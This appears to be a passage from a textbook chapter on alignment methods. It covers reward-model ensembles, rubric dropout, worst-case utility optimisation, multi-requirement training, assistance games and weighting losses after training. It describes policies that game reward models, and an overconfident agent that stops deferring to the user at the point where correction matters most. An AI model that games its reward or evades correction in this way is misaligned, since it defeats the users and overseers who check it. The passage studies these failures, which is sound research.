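Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The extra models cost money to train and run, and all the models can make the same mistake, such as giving a high score to code with a security flaw that no rater noticed.

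Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout is a way to stop a policy from relying on any one flaw in the reward, and it takes less compute because it needs no extra calls to the judge. It drops a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step. On the science questions, the final score was about 53% with dropout and 46% without it. The score with dropout had still fallen by more than 16 points from its peak, so dropout slows overoptimisation but doesn't prevent it.

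### Planning for the worst utility

People's answers usually fit many utility functions. Robust optimisation chooses the action that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_a\ \min_{u \in U}\ \sum_x p(x \mid a)\,u(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of utility functions that fit the answers.

Suppose the restaurant's meals $m$ and satisfaction $s$ each run from 0 to 1 and must satisfy $m^2 + s^2 \le 1$. The owner's utility is $wm + (1-w)s$, and we know from their answers only that $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the software uses $w = 0.8$ but the true value is 0.2, the owner gets a utility of 0.39, when 0.82 was possible. Robust optimisation sets $m$ and $s$ equal, which gives a utility of 0.71 whatever $w$ is. This is at most 0.12 below the utility the software could achieve if it used the true $w$.

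Optimising for the worst case over a set of utility functions protects well against an uncertain trade-off, but not against errors the set doesn't cover. If we widen the set to be safe, almost every action scores very badly under some utility function in it, and the optimiser may do nothing. Minimax regret, which we used earlier to choose questions, is less pessimistic because it compares each option with the best alternative under the same utility function.

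In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the single objective with many separate requirements, each with its own threshold. A self-driving car might have to imitate human drivers reasonably well and have few collisions in dangerous situations. Imitating people better than required can't make up for too many collisions. To check for gaps, developers test the system on requirements they left out of training.

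The test can take a lot of work. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements to measure the gap between old and new requirements to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the kinds of requirements that people thought to write.

### Systems that ask or defer

All the methods so far fix the estimates and then optimise cautiously. In an assistance game, the agent keeps learning what the person wants while it acts. Both receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what it is, so the agent has a reason to watch, ask and sometimes wait.

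Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the user knows which is true and can stop the plan, deferring to them is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$, so it is the best choice as long as $e$ is below 40%.

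But if the agent becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so it defers only if the user errs less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from a wrong assumption about how people choose, the agent stops deferring when its user most needs to correct it. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly finds that an agent never asks a person whom it expects always to give the wrong instruction, however uncertain the agent is.

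Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the agent has to plan for every goal the person might have. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduced a method that works in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a structure without being told what the structure is. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and the method produced much more effective assistants than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The method needs a model of how people respond to the assistant, and any errors in that model will affect what the assistant learns about their goals.

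### Keeping utilities out of the model's training

An optimiser's model often comes from training a predictor, and developers often make worse mistakes count more in the training loss. For example, if missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they make missed cases count 99 times as much. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that this weighting can produce worse decisions, even when those decisions are judged by the weighted loss.

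They trained networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, either with the 99-to-1 weights or without them. For the unweighted networks, they applied the weights afterwards, by converting each predicted probability $q$ into

$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}.$$

Applying the weights afterwards gave an average weighted loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 for weighted training. It was better in all five runs and at every stage of training. The utility of the resulting diagnoses was about 6% higher.

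Their explanation is that a predictor has to learn what an X-ray shows as well as choose what to report. The weights correct the choice but weaken the incentive to learn. Under the weighted loss, the best report for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for one with a 90% chance it is 99.9%. Learning to tell these patients apart therefore reduces the network's loss only slightly.

The benefit was smaller for other conditions. For two of the four diseases tested, the average utility of the diagnoses was the same whether the weights were applied during training or afterwards. Weighting afterwards also had a lower loss in tests on ordinary photographs. The experiments cover only classification, and Autor and colleagues note that training with weights could help when the early stages of learning are very easy. Leaving the weights out was worse than training with them.

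Estimating the model and the utility function separately, and combining them only when choosing an action, lets developers change the utility function without retraining the model. With accurate probabilities, a doctor who uses the 99-to-1 weights should treat anyone with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia. If the hospital later decides that 20 to 1 is fairer, the threshold rises to about 5% and the network stays the same. Developers still need to check that the probabilities are accurate near the threshold, because a network that reports 1% for patients whose real chance is 3% would leave many of them untreated.
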